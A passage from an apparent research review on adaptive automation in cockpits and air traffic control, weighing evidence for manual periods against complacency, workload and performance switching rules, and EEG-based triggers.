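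There are reasons not to go that far yet. The aid in these studies gave a diagnosis only when something had gone wrong, so participants had something specific to check. A pilot backing up gauge software has to check without a prompt. Experiencing failures reduced participants' tendency to rely on the aid without checking it, but may not have eliminated it. Exposure to many failures also didn't help the people whose software was a constant 56.25% reliable, who had seven failures to catch in each block of automation. However, they missed most of them, and people can't learn to be careful from failures they don't notice. In training, the experimenter can make sure people see the failure.

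Just telling people how well they are doing seems to be less useful. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which the type of performance feedback, including messages of success or failure, had no significant effect on how many automation failures people detected.

Extra checking may not always be enough. Manzey and colleagues concluded that people accept wrong advice in three ways: they don't check fully, they find contradictory information but discount it, or they look at it without taking it in. Lower trust would plausibly help with the first two, but looking more often is less likely to fix the third. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with the cockpit battery. Moving the automated gauges away from the edge of the screen did not reduce complacency, and they attribute the misses to a failure of attention, not to where people were looking. The student pilots in Lyu and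 colleagues' study, who glanced at their instruments more often after manual periods, would therefore not necessarily have caught more faults.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to vary only what happens during the ten minutes. After 40 minutes of automation, one group would monitor by hand as usual, with 16 malfunctions. A second would monitor by hand with only two malfunctions. For a third, the software would appear to run normally but miss all 16, and a tone after each malfunction would tell people about any they had overlooked. A fourth would leave the gauges to the software and swap one of the manual tasks for something new. A control group would continue as before. The software would then run normally for everyone, and the experimenter would count failures caught and false alarms.

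| What happens for ten minutes | If people relearn the faults | If people expect more faults | If people trust the software less | If a change relieves monotony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual monitoring, 16 malfunctions | Gain | Gain, with more false alarms | Little or no gain | Gain |
| Manual monitoring, 2 malfunctions | Small gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Gain |
| Software on, missing all 16 | Gain | Gain, with more false alarms | Gain | Little or no gain |
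| Software on, different manual task | No gain | No gain | No gain | Gain |

The most informative comparison is between manual monitoring with 16 malfunctions and software that misses all 16. Both groups see the same faults and must make the same responses, but only one is officially doing the task by hand. If both improve equally, the manual handover adds nothing. If only the manual group improves, taking responsibility for the task matters in a way that none of the four explanations captures well. The comparison with only two malfunctions is also useful in practice, because manual periods in a real cockpit would contain very few faults. If the benefit depends on encountering many faults, a pilot who takes over working gauges for ten minutes may gain nothing.

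Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Existing studies each cover part of it, but they use different tasks and measures, so their results can't simply be combined. Detecting a gain of 15 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 30 points, would take 64 people per group, or 320 for five groups. Detecting differences between two groups that both improve would take more.

### How long the benefit lasts

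The longest follow-up in the early experiments was 40 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues observed four ten-minute blocks of automation after the manual period, one before the break between sessions and three after it, and stopped at the end of the third session. The experiment with two manual periods ended 40 minutes after the second one. These experiments don't show whether a manual period makes a pilot more watchful the next day.

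The gain seems to have faded slowly within those 40 minutes. Singh and colleagues give the average improvement as 21.8% for the group that always had a manual period and 21.4% for the group that had one only after poor monitoring. These must be percentage points, because adding that many points to the starting level of 35% is a relative gain of about 62%, which matches the 62% "overall benefit" in the early report. Detection therefore averaged about 57% over the four blocks after the manual period. It was about 60% in the first block, so it must have averaged roughly 55% in the other three, still well above the initial 35%.

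One of the Navy's guidelines is less favorable. According to Morrison, detection returned to its level at the start of the experiment and then declined at essentially the same rate as before. If both statements were exactly true of the gauges, average detection would have been the same in the 40 minutes before the manual period and the 40 minutes after it, but it was about 35% before and 57% after. The guideline may be a loose summary, or it may describe results for the other automated tasks. Either way, it is a poor basis for calculating when the benefit ends.

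Experienced pilots kept more of their gain in detecting malfunctions when they had repeated manual periods. In a study that Singh and colleagues summarise, pilots detected about as many malfunctions after the software resumed the task as they had while doing it by hand, and 29% more than before the first manual period. The study compared the same pilots earlier and later, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

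How quickly the benefit fades is a clue to its cause. An expectation of frequent faults should weaken with every ten minutes without a fault, as it does in the simple learning rule, and relief from monotony should also wear off quickly. Lower trust could last much longer, because failures affect people more than reliable performance does. Knowledge of what a fault looks like should last longest. The slow decline over 40 minutes fits the more durable causes better, but this evidence comes from a few small groups and rounded figures. A new experiment could easily test the same people again a day later. If they still monitored better than the controls, a brief change in expectation would be an unlikely explanation.

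## What can trigger a switch between automatic and manual control?

In the early experiments, the gain from a manual period began to shrink within 40 minutes, so a pilot who depended on manual periods would need them repeatedly. There would have to be a rule for when each one starts and ends. That rule might also need to cover shifting work to the automation when the pilot has too much.

Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 theory report described four ways to trigger a switch: critical events, measurements of the pilot's workload, the pilot's physiological signals, and performance predicted by a model. The list has changed little since. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009) lists critical events, measured performance, physiology, models of the operator, and hybrids of these. Heart, brain and eye signals pose their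 own technical problems. Most other triggers are based on time, an external event, the person's performance, or an estimate of how much work the current tasks demand.

### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed schedule is the simplest trigger. The model-based rule in the 1996 experiment was one example. A schedule needs no measurements, and pilots can know in advance when a task will come back. This is an advantage because critics have objected that adaptive automation could make systems less predictable, as Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) acknowledge in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. But a schedule treats all pilots alike and ignores current conditions, so it may return the gauges to a pilot who was monitoring them well, or do so during an emergency.

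A critical event is one that designers decide in advance should cause a switch. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski use such events as a safety net on a warship, where the crew must identify every aircraft and vessel around them. If the crew have not identified one by the time it comes within a set distance, or have not engaged an approaching missile, the computer steps in for that one aircraft, vessel or missile. This can happen even when the crew are not overloaded, since they may have been looking elsewhere. The response to a critical event need not reassign a task. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) give the example of a system that holds back all but the most essential alerts while a pilot lands with an engine on fire.

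Event triggers work only for events that the designers foresaw, and unlike performance triggers, they don't account for how well the operator is doing. In many laboratory studies, researchers measure performance with an extra task added for the purpose. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unfeasible in real work, where performance has to be measured on the job itself.

A trigger meant to detect complacency is especially hard to build, because scoring a person's monitoring requires a record of which malfunctions the software missed, and software that could detect those malfunctions would not have missed them. Experimenters have this record because they plant the malfunctions. Designers of a working system would also have to plant test failures, and many of them, because a score based on only a few is unreliable. At the malfunction rate of the reliability experiment, software that is 87.5%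 reliable leaves a person eight failures to catch in 40 minutes. Someone who catches 70% in the long run would still catch four or fewer of the eight about 19% of the time. A 57% standard like the one in the early experiment would then return the gauges to them unnecessarily.

The naval system partly avoids this problem. The crew and the computer each keep their own identification of every track, and the software counts the differences and times the crew's responses to them. If the differences accumulate, the crew have probably fallen behind. De Greef and Arciszewski combine the two measures because significant differences are rare and response times vary widely. However, an officer who adopts the computer's identifications would produce no differences, so the method is probably better at detecting overload than complacency.

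The fourth kind of trigger is an estimate of workload based on the tasks themselves. The naval system uses a model by Neerincx with three components: how much of the time the person is occupied, how demanding the information processing is, and how often they have to switch tasks. One rule of thumb is that tasks should occupy people for no more than 70 to 80% of the available time. If steering takes 33 seconds of every minute, and fuel management and the gauges take 9 seconds each, the pilot is occupied 85% of the time. Automating the gauges reduces this to 70%.

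De Greef and Arciszewski tested whether the number and kind of tracks could predict workload. Eighteen students handled scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 acted hostile, and rated their workload every 100 seconds. The average ratings differed significantly between all three scenarios. This supports the model, but the scenarios differed greatly, and a trigger would have to detect much smaller changes from minute to minute.

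A task model can also trigger a change before performance declines, which a performance trigger can't do. For example, Brand and Schulte (2021) built a software assistant for military helicopter crews that identifies their current and future tasks and their workload, and adjusts its support accordingly. But a task model estimates what the work demands of a typical person, so it can't detect that a particular pilot is tired. Partly for such reasons, *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation* recommends combining the pilot's momentary performance and state with information about the aircraft.

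### From a measurement to a switch

Once designers have chosen a measurement, they need a procedure that turns it into switches. It can run as a loop:

1. Measure. The system takes a reading, such as a workload score from 0 to 100, every ten seconds.
2. Smooth. It averages the reading with earlier ones, so that a single odd value does not cause a switch.
3. Compare. It checks the smoothed score against a threshold.
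4. Check the dwell time. If the task has been in its current mode for less than a set minimum, the system leaves it there.
5. Switch. Otherwise, the task changes hands.
6. Notify. The system tells the person, ideally before the change takes effect, and the loop starts again.

Smoothing makes the score steadier but delays the response. A common method moves the smoothed score S a fraction a of the way towards each new reading x:

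S(new) = S(old) + a × (x − S(old))

With a = 0.2, smoothing reduces random scatter in the readings to a third of its original size. But if the pilot's workload jumps from 50 to 90, the next four smoothed scores are 58, 64.4, 69.5 and 73.6, so the score takes 40 seconds to cross a threshold of 70. That could be too slow for a pilot in trouble, but it would hardly matter for a manual period that could begin at any time in the next 15 minutes.

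The choice of threshold can cause a worse problem. Suppose monitoring the gauges by hand adds 20 points to a pilot's workload score, and a system checks the score once a minute without smoothing. With a single threshold, the system automates the gauges when the score is above 70 and returns them to the pilot otherwise. With two thresholds, it automates them above 70 and returns them only below 40. The pilot starts out monitoring the gauges by hand, and his other tasks become more demanding for a while, then ease.

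| Minute | Points from other tasks | Score, one threshold | Action | Score, two thresholds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | None | 60 | None |
| 2 | 55 | 75 | Automate | 75 | Automate |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | Return | 60 | None |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | Automate | 60 | None |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | Return | 60 | None |
| 6 | 55 | 75 | Automate | 55 | None |
| 7 | 45 | 45 | Return | 45 | None |
| 8 | 35 | 55 | None | 35 | Return |
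| 9 | 35 | 55 | None | 55 | None |

The single threshold produces six switches in nine minutes, and the pair produces two. With one threshold, automating the gauges lowers the score, the lower score triggers their return to manual control, and that raises the score again. This cycle repeats as long as the other tasks contribute between 50 and 70 points, even if those tasks don't change.

With two thresholds, the same cycle would occur only if the score rose above 70 when the pilot had the task and fell below 40 when he didn't, so the task would have to add more than 30 points. In general, the gap between the thresholds should be larger than the workload the task adds, plus a margin for noise in the readings. The two queue lengths that Rouse's group took from queueing theory serve the same purpose.

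A minimum dwell time doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the single-threshold system had to leave the gauges in each mode for at least three minutes, it would automate them after minute 2 and return them after minute 5. The pilot would then have to keep them through minute 6 with a score of 75. The system would switch less often, but one switch would come at a bad moment.

### Complacency and heavy workload

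The two-threshold rule still has a flaw if its purpose is to prevent complacency, because a workload trigger keeps a task automated while the person is least likely to notice its failures. People in the 1993 experiments monitored the automated gauges poorly only when they had other work to do. In the example, the software controls the gauges from minute 3 to minute 8, which includes the pilot's busiest minutes. If the other tasks stayed at 60 points for an hour, the software would keep the gauges for the whole hour.

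Automating tasks when workload is high makes sense if the purpose is to relieve the operator. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (Teo et al., 2018) describes a robot teammate that takes over some of an overloaded operator's tasks and returns full control when the workload becomes manageable. But the same rule can't also be relied on to provide manual periods when the operator's monitoring is at its worst.

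One solution is to exchange tasks. If steering accounts for 30 of the pilot's 60 workload points and the gauges would add 20, the system could give him the gauges and let the autopilot steer, which would lower his score to 50. He might then become complacent about the autopilot, so the tasks would have to keep rotating. He would also have to adjust to two changes at once. A cruder solution is a timer that returns the gauges after a maximum period whatever the workload, which means accepting a score of 80 for a while.

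In 1999, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn proposed a third solution, in which the automation helps the pilot when workload is high and the pilot takes a task back when workload is low. They had already reported benefits from each measure separately and wanted to find out whether the two worked together. In the associated research, pilots qualified to fly on instruments flew a light-aircraft simulator while the researchers recorded their performance, their own workload ratings, their heart-rate variability and their eye movements. The researchers compared adaptation matched to workload with non-adaptive control conditions and reported systematic benefits from the adaptive system.

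This is encouraging, and testing pilots makes it more relevant to aviation than most of the laboratory work. But the combination's benefit could come entirely from the help at busy times. The case for the manual periods also assumes that a pilot who monitors the gauges by hand during a quiet cruise will still be alert to the software's failures during a busy approach. The 1996 experiment can't establish this because its participants had the same three tasks before and after the manual period. A better test would give one group of pilots only the help, another only the manual periods, and a third both, then count the automation failures each group missed during the approach.

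### Tests of performance triggers

Most experiments on triggers have given people help when they were struggling, so they provide only indirect evidence about manual periods. Many also lack a static-automation control, which is needed to show that the trigger is useful. If people perform better with adaptive help than with none, help that was always on might have worked just as well. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation*, notes that numerous studies compare manual with adaptive systems, but few examine the rules for turning automation on and off.

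Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser had 16 adults each complete twelve five-minute missions supervising a simulated uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicle. Participants identified targets, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio call signs and pressed a key whenever an icon on the map changed position. In a preliminary experiment without automation, 16 participants each completed eight missions. They caught 35% of the position changes during ordinary work and 13% when a status bar flashed at the same moment.

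In the main experiment, each person worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they did everything themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point only if the person had caught fewer than half of the first four map changes. A spoken and written message announced that the software had turned on, and the software then stayed on until the end.

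In the second half of the missions, people caught 22.6% of the changes in the manual condition, 42.9% in the static condition and 57.8% in the adaptive condition. The improvement from static to adaptive, about 35% in relative terms, was significant. People also rated their workload lowest with adaptive help (23.8 out of 100, against 32.5 with static help and 42.5 with none). They answered more questions about the situation correctly with either kind of help than with none, but adaptive and static help did not differ significantly.

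This result provides little evidence that responding to performance made the help more useful, because the system withheld the software in only four of the 64 adaptive missions, all among the 32 easier ones. In the other 60, people got the same software at the same moment as in the static condition. Even if those four missions had improved from no changes caught to all of them, the overall average would have risen by only about 6 points, while the actual gap was 15. Selective help therefore can't explain the advantage, though chance or some unnoticed difference between the conditions might.

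Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that the adaptive system evened out people's performance. In the first set of easier missions, the three people who worked without the software started ahead of the other 13, and the two groups finished about even. But the system had selected those three because they scored high on just four events, so their scores would probably have dropped somewhat anyway.

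De Greef and Arciszewski tested their naval triggers on eight experienced members of the Royal Netherlands Navy in demanding 20-minute scenarios. Performance was clearly better in the adaptive mode than in the same system's non-adaptive mode, while workload ratings and trust did not differ. The comparison does not show whether the same amount of automation at fixed times would have helped just as much.

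Hilburn came closer to the necessary comparison in air traffic control, testing workload-triggered aiding against a fixed manual schedule and a fixed automated one. When traffic was heavy, controllers' pupils were about equally wide under the two fixed schedules. Hilburn suggests that their pupils may already have been as wide as workload could make them, in which case pupil size could not have shown whether automation reduced workload.

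### How the rule's settings matter

Other researchers have focused on the details of the switching rule. Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) and Calhoun, Ruff, Spriggs and Murray (2012) simulated one person supervising several uncrewed aircraft. Their system adjusted the level of automation of an image-analysis task (how much of it the software did by itself) according to the person's performance on several kinds of task. Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, says both experiments showed the potential of adaptive automation. However, the findings she reports in her introduction are about how the settings affected switching, not how adaptive automation compared with static automation.

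The 2012 experiment used different performance thresholds for raising and lowering the level of automation. According to Miller, this helped to keep the image task at a lower level, where people are less likely to become complacent or lose track. Besides preventing oscillation, separate thresholds can make a system favour manual control if a person has to do very badly before the software takes on more work, but only fairly well before it gives work back.

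Miller tested whether the trigger should give more weight to important tasks. One group used a system that treated poor performance on every task equally, and the other used a system that weighted each task by its priority. Overall performance did not differ significantly, but people with the weighted system were significantly less surprised by what the automation did and tended to rate its changes as a better match for their own performance. This suggests that people find a switch easier to understand when it follows from something they consider important. It doesn't show that either system was better than static automation, because both were adaptive. Participants also preferred changes that followed their workload, and Miller recommended a hybrid trigger with thresholds set for each person.

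In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared two triggers, performance and heart rate, and two responses, reallocating the whole task or changing only part of it. Heart rate combined with partial changes led to nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from each other. Heart rate was not a bad trigger in itself, since it worked as well as performance when the whole task was reallocated. Lagu also reports that adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but the abstract doesn't specify a control condition with static automation, so the reduction can't be attributed to the trigger.

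A second experiment in the dissertation examined whether the level of automation settled over time. Lagu found no strong evidence of settling within 30 minutes and concluded that it takes longer than that. The evidence doesn't quite support this conclusion, because the level may have settled without the experiment detecting it. Designers should still check whether their systems settle, because a system that is still adjusting after half an hour may be responding to the effects of its own changes, as the single-threshold system did in the example.

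Rusnock examined rules for withdrawing automation and returning the work to the person. She used a computer simulation of an operator who receives reports from several uncrewed vehicles and looks for threats and changes. The simulation drew on data from human participants, and its workload predictions correlated highly with established rating scales. Rusnock compared adaptive rules with each other, not with static automation.

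In the simulation, withdrawing automation after a set time was better for reducing workload, while withdrawing it when workload fell below a threshold was better for maintaining situation awareness. Rusnock also found that the threshold for turning automation on could involve a trade-off between workload and situation awareness, depending on how demanding the task was. A designer who wants to keep an operator familiar with a task therefore has some reason to prefer a return threshold to a timer, provided that the gap between the on and off thresholds is wide enough to prevent repeated switching. But the simulation only calculated situation awareness, and an experiment with people would be needed to show whether they actually know more about the system.

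## Can physiological signals time the switch?

Researchers have built several systems in which signals from a person's brain or eyes switch a task between automatic and manual control. There is much less evidence that the signals make the switches more useful. Testing this requires yoked control, in which some people get the switches that another person's signals produced. Two experiments did this with brain signals. In one, people performed better when their own signals set the timing, but in the other the timing made no significant difference.

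Performance triggers can't easily detect complacency, because the software has no record of the failures it missed. Physiological triggers might help, since a pilot's inattention may show in his brain activity even while he sits still with nothing to do. Some studies have used heart rate as a trigger, but most use the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp.

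### The engagement index

The EEG mixes waves of different speeds, and software can measure how much power lies in each band of frequencies. Theta waves run at 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha waves at 8 to 13 and beta waves at 13 to 22. In broad terms, beta power rises when people are alert, and alpha and theta power rise as they relax or become drowsy. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) combined the three bands into an engagement index:

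E = beta / (alpha + theta)

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, rescale this ratio by multiplying it by 20, which gives an index between about 2 and 20. If a pilot's EEG power is 27% beta, 25% alpha and 20% theta, the index is 20 × 27 / 45 = 12. If beta drops to 18% after half an hour of watching the autopilot, and alpha and theta each rise to 30%, the index falls to 20 × 18 / 60 = 6.

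Bailey and colleagues calculated the index over the latest 20 seconds and updated it every 2 seconds. The system compared each value with a baseline, the person's average during 20 minutes of practice. The person had to steer by hand when the index fell below the baseline, and the autopilot took over when it rose above. The reasoning is that supervising a machine demands too little of people, so manual work should push a falling index back up. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the change, as a thermostat does.

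The opposite rule, positive feedback, automates the task when the index falls and returns it to manual control when the index rises. This would be undesirable in a cockpit, but it helps to test the index. Suppose the baseline is 8, and steering moves the index towards 10 while supervising moves it towards 6. Under negative feedback, the task keeps switching between manual and automated control, because each mode pushes the index across the baseline. Under positive feedback, each mode keeps the index on the same side of the baseline, so the task stays in that mode. If the index varied around 8 regardless of the task, it would cross the baseline about equally often under both rules. A large difference in the number of switches therefore shows that the index responds to what the person is doing.

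Passing this test doesn't show that a low index predicts missed failures. Steering involves moving a joystick, so the index could be responding partly to physical activity.

A low index can also have more than one cause. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which harder tasks raised theta power and lowered alpha power. Suppose the pilot's work becomes much harder, so that theta rises from 20% to 35%, alpha falls from 25% to 18% and beta stays at 27%. The index drops from 12 to about 10. If his baseline were 11, the system would give him more to do when he was already overloaded.

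Tiredness poses a similar difficulty. Mehta and Parasuraman (2013), in *Neuroergonomics*, review studies of why people detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on. Researchers once blamed falling arousal, which a manual task might correct. Later studies of blood flow to the brain pointed to exhausted mental resources instead. Blood flow fell along with detection, but it stayed level when people watched the same display without detecting anything, even though that should have been the least arousing condition. A person with exhausted resources probably needs a rest rather than a period of manual work.

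### From reverse feedback to yoked controls

Researchers at Old Dominion University in Virginia and NASA's Langley Research Center, including Prinzel, Freeman, Scerbo and Pope, developed the index into what they called a closed-loop system, in which the signal changes the task and the task changes the signal. According to Bailey and colleagues, Freeman and colleagues (1999) used it to switch the tracking task in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery and found more accurate manual tracking under negative than under positive feedback. Freeman and colleagues and Prinzel and colleagues both reported similar results in 2000.

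Positive feedback is a poor baseline for judging usefulness because it is designed to drive people to extremes. The negative-feedback rule could do better just by being less harmful. Prinzel and colleagues also compared their adaptive system with fully manual tracking and found that it improved tracking by about 15%. This is a fairer comparison, but people who get regular breaks from steering might steer better regardless of when the breaks come.

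O’Hara and Higgins describe an experiment that addresses that objection with yoked controls, which they cite as Sebok and colleagues (2003). Students tracked by hand until their EEG indicated rising workload, and then automation helped them. Yoked students got the same help on a schedule set by someone else's EEG, and a third group got help at random times. The students whose own EEG set the timing tracked better than both other groups and rated their workload lower.

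That is good evidence that timing can matter when the purpose is to relieve busy people. But the researchers measured tracking accuracy, not whether people noticed when an automated system failed.

### The experiments by Bailey and colleagues

In Bailey and colleagues' first experiment, participants had to catch malfunctions that the automation missed. Forty undergraduates took part, and the researchers dropped four who could not do the tasks adequately. Participants managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges. The software missed 10% of the malfunctions for half of the participants and 35% for the others. Only the tracking task switched between automatic and manual control. For half of the participants, their own EEG triggered the switches. Each of the others got the same switches as a partner in the EEG group.

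All participants worked for three 15-minute trials. After each trial, the screen went blank and participants reported the last readings of five additional displays, such as oil pressure. This was the measure of situation awareness.

The two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, failure detection or rated workload. People whose own EEG set the timing caught 87% of the failures, compared with 77% for the yoked group, but they did slightly worse at tracking and fuel management. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the groups may have set their priorities differently.

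The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With 18 people per group, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 0.9 standard deviations, by the formula used earlier for the 1996 experiment and its successors. The ten-point gap in failure detection was about 0.37 standard deviations, if the published standard deviations describe differences between people. The experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and a reliable test would need more than 110 people per group.

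The one favourable result concerned people prone to complacency. Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on their complacency about everyday automated devices, and the researchers split them into halves by score. The more complacent half recalled about 55% of the display readings, and the less complacent half recalled 73%. Among yoked participants, whose switches were controlled by someone else's EEG, the more complacent people recalled much less than the others, but among participants using their own EEG, the two halves recalled similar amounts. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a brain-based system may protect the awareness of people prone to complacency.

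The evidence for this conclusion is modest. The interaction had a p-value of 0.015, but the researchers tested five outcome measures, and a strict correction for five tests would require a value below 0.01. The conclusion also depends on complacent people doing better with their own signals than with someone else's, but the researchers list significant follow-up differences only between the complacent yoked group and the two less complacent groups.

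The second experiment replaced the EEG with a button. Another 40 undergraduates took part, again with four exclusions. Half could press the space bar whenever they wanted the autopilot to steer for ten seconds, and the others received a partner's switches. People with the button managed the fuel significantly worse than their yoked partners and rated their workload higher (73 against 61 out of 100). Most people with the button had the autopilot on for only about 7% of the time, or around 19 presses in 45 minutes.

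People who pressed more often tracked less accurately and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues argue that deciding when to press is an extra task that takes attention from the other tasks. The difference from the yoked group supports this, since both groups received the same switches. The link with frequent pressing is weaker evidence, because people who were already struggling had more reason to ask for help.

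The researchers then compared the EEG group from the first experiment with the button group from the second. Performance did not differ significantly, but the EEG group rated its workload about 15 points lower, which the researchers treat as an advantage of the brain-based system. However, most of the gap seems to come from the workload the button added. Yoked participants in the button experiment, who had no EEG system and no decisions to make, averaged 60.5, almost the same as the EEG group's 58.6.

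Neither experiment tested a manual period as this report uses the term. The software monitored the gauges throughout, so participants never got back the task whose failures they had to catch. The autopilot also ran for very short periods, and the researchers set the button to ten seconds because automatic periods in the EEG experiment averaged that long. So the experiments tested whether rapidly switching one task between manual and automatic control keeps people alert enough to supervise another.

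### What a yoked control can show

Both members of a yoked pair get the same number of switches, the same time in each mode and the same intervals between changes. If people do better when their own signals trigger the switches, the reason must be the match between the switches and their own state. But a yoked control can't show whether switching is worthwhile at all, which requires a third group with static automation. Bailey and colleagues didn't include one, and neither did the experiment with a random group, as O'Hara and Higgins describe it.

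The following detection rates are invented, but they show why the third group matters.

| Static automation | Yoked switches | Own signals | What a designer could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 72% | Badly timed switches do harm, and well-timed ones barely help |
| 70% | 84% | 85% | Switching helps, but a simple timer would probably do |
| 70% | 75% | 85% | Timing adds enough that the equipment might be worthwhile |

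In the first row, people do 12 points better with their own signals than with someone else's, a larger gap than in the third row, yet the system is hardly worth installing. In the second row, a study with only the two switching groups would show no difference between them, although switching also counteracted complacency and halved the misses.

A yoked schedule can also suit its recipient by chance. If everyone's attention declines after about 30 minutes, a partner's signals will trigger a switch at roughly the right time for both. The experiment would then show little benefit from using each person's own signals, and designers could use a fixed schedule based on the typical pattern. Such a match is plausible for slow changes over a session, but much less so for ten-second switches.

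### Air traffic controllers and drone operators

Other researchers have tested physiological triggers in more realistic work, but mostly without the control groups needed to judge the timing. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Wilson and Russell (2007) in which people controlled four simulated drones and chose targets to bomb while the system monitored their brain, heart and eye signals. When the signals indicated that the operator's load was too high, the system slowed the targets and moved messages about the drones' condition to where they could be read faster. Performance was 50% better than with no aid, but O'Hara and Higgins point out that the experiment did not include a static aid. Slower targets leave more time to decide, so they would probably have helped at any moment.

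Aricò and colleagues tested 12 student air traffic controllers finishing their training in Toulouse. Each handled two 15-minute scenarios that began easy and became hard. In one, the system changed the radar display whenever the EEG indicated high workload. It hid irrelevant aircraft, suppressed all but critical alarms, and highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking on the radio. In the other, the display never changed.

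The aids came on more often in the hard part than in the easy part, as intended. With the aids available, reaction times were shorter (p = 0.045) and the EEG measure of workload in the hard part was lower (p = 0.04). The students' own workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068). Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent aids could reduce workload too far, but did not test them. In their experiment, traffic always became heavy in the last five minutes, so a timer could have turned on the same aids at nearly the right time.

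Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, came much closer to the idea of a manual period with a system that returned work to people whose attention seemed to be fading. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport in two 45-minute scenarios, in random order. Software issued routine instructions and solved conflicts, and the controllers were to step in only when aircraft came dangerously close. In one scenario, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the system checked the controller's EEG every five minutes. If it mostly indicated low vigilance, the controller had to handle more traffic by hand until vigilance recovered.

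Controllers' EEG indicated low vigilance 39% of the time with the adaptive system and 60% of the time with constant automation. Between the first and last five minutes, the average vigilance score dropped by 21% with the adaptive system and by 50% with constant automation. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner with the adaptive system (p = 0.045).

These results show that returning work changed the controllers' brain signals, but not that it made them better supervisors. The score that triggered the changes was also the main outcome, and more hands-on work might raise it without making controllers better at noticing conflicts. Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure performance, because controllers had almost nothing to do while the automation worked. Any of three other features of the manual mode could also have changed where controllers looked. The display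 highlighted any aircraft that the controller had not looked at for the time it took to fly 1.5 nautical miles (about 22 seconds at 250 knots), and the system asked questions about the traffic and enlarged the controller's sector.

Di Flumeri and colleagues had planned to treat more frequent fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) as a sign of vigilance, but controllers made fewer with the adaptive system, 4.3 a second compared with 4.6. The researchers then argued that fewer, longer fixations meant more careful processing. That may be true, but fixation frequency provides very little support for the system if either an increase or a decrease can count in its favor.

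They also acknowledge that they did not test randomly timed changes, which they expected to help too, though less. If so, part of the benefit would come from the manual work itself, as in the 1996 experiment, and a system without electrodes could provide that part.

### Predicting mistakes instead of workload

Physiological signals could also change how readily an automated system raises an alarm. In *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, Zhou and Liao (2023) propose a system for people who look for hazards in images of building sites. It would raise alarms more readily when the observer's EEG suggested that they were likely to miss something.

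Researchers recorded the EEG of 70 construction workers who judged 120 images as hazardous or safe. They sorted the workers into high, medium and low performers by accuracy, then trained a neural network to identify each worker's group from the EEG. The network was right about 70% of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time if the groups were equal in size, but they may not have been.

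This is still far from a working trigger. Zhou and Liao did not build the alerting system, and their groups describe people, whereas a trigger has to detect when one person's attention has lapsed. They also split the data 80:20 without saying whether they kept each worker's recordings together. If the same workers appeared in both training and testing, the network could have recognised individual workers whose performance group it had already learned.

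### Practical obstacles

A physiological measure has to work while people blink, talk and move. Blinks contaminate the theta band, so Aricò and colleagues corrected for them with an extra electrode on the forehead, then discarded two-second stretches of the recording with implausibly large values, drifts or jumps. Bailey and colleagues used a similar automatic check, which typically rejected less than 1% of a participant's data in earlier research they cite. But controllers and pilots constantly speak and reach for things, perhaps most when they are busiest, so the recording could be poorest when the system most needs it.

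The signals also fluctuate quickly. Wilson and Russell warned that a system which follows every change may disrupt the task it is supposed to support. Aricò and colleagues averaged their workload measure over 30 seconds, a period they chose with controllers as a compromise between steadiness and speed. Their threshold for high workload averaged 0.48. If the unaveraged measure jumped from 0.3 to 0.7, the 30-second average would take about 14 seconds to pass the threshold.

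Brain activity differs between people, so the systems must be calibrated for each person. Aricò and colleagues had every student work through an easy and a hard scenario for three minutes each, and their software told the two apart with about 75% accuracy. Di Flumeri and colleagues used a 15-minute session of supervision and assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five. Software trained this way might learn to recognise anything that changes with time, including a gradual change in the contact between electrode and skin. Mehta and Parasuraman note that the stability of such measures within and between people still needed more rigorous testing. An airline, for example, would need to know whether a calibration still works several days later.

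Classification errors add up over a shift. Mehta and Parasuraman give 70 to 85% as the typical accuracy of real-time systems in 2013. Suppose a controller's vigilance is low 20% of the time, and a system that is right 80% of the time checks it every five minutes. In 100 checks, a little over eight hours, the system would detect 16 of the 20 periods of low vigilance. It would also wrongly flag 16 of the 80 periods when the controller was alert, so half of its manual periods would be unnecessary. The same 32 manual periods at random times would cover only about 6 of the 20 periods of low vigilance. Whether catching ten more justifies the equipment depends on how much harm low vigilance and unnecessary manual periods do.

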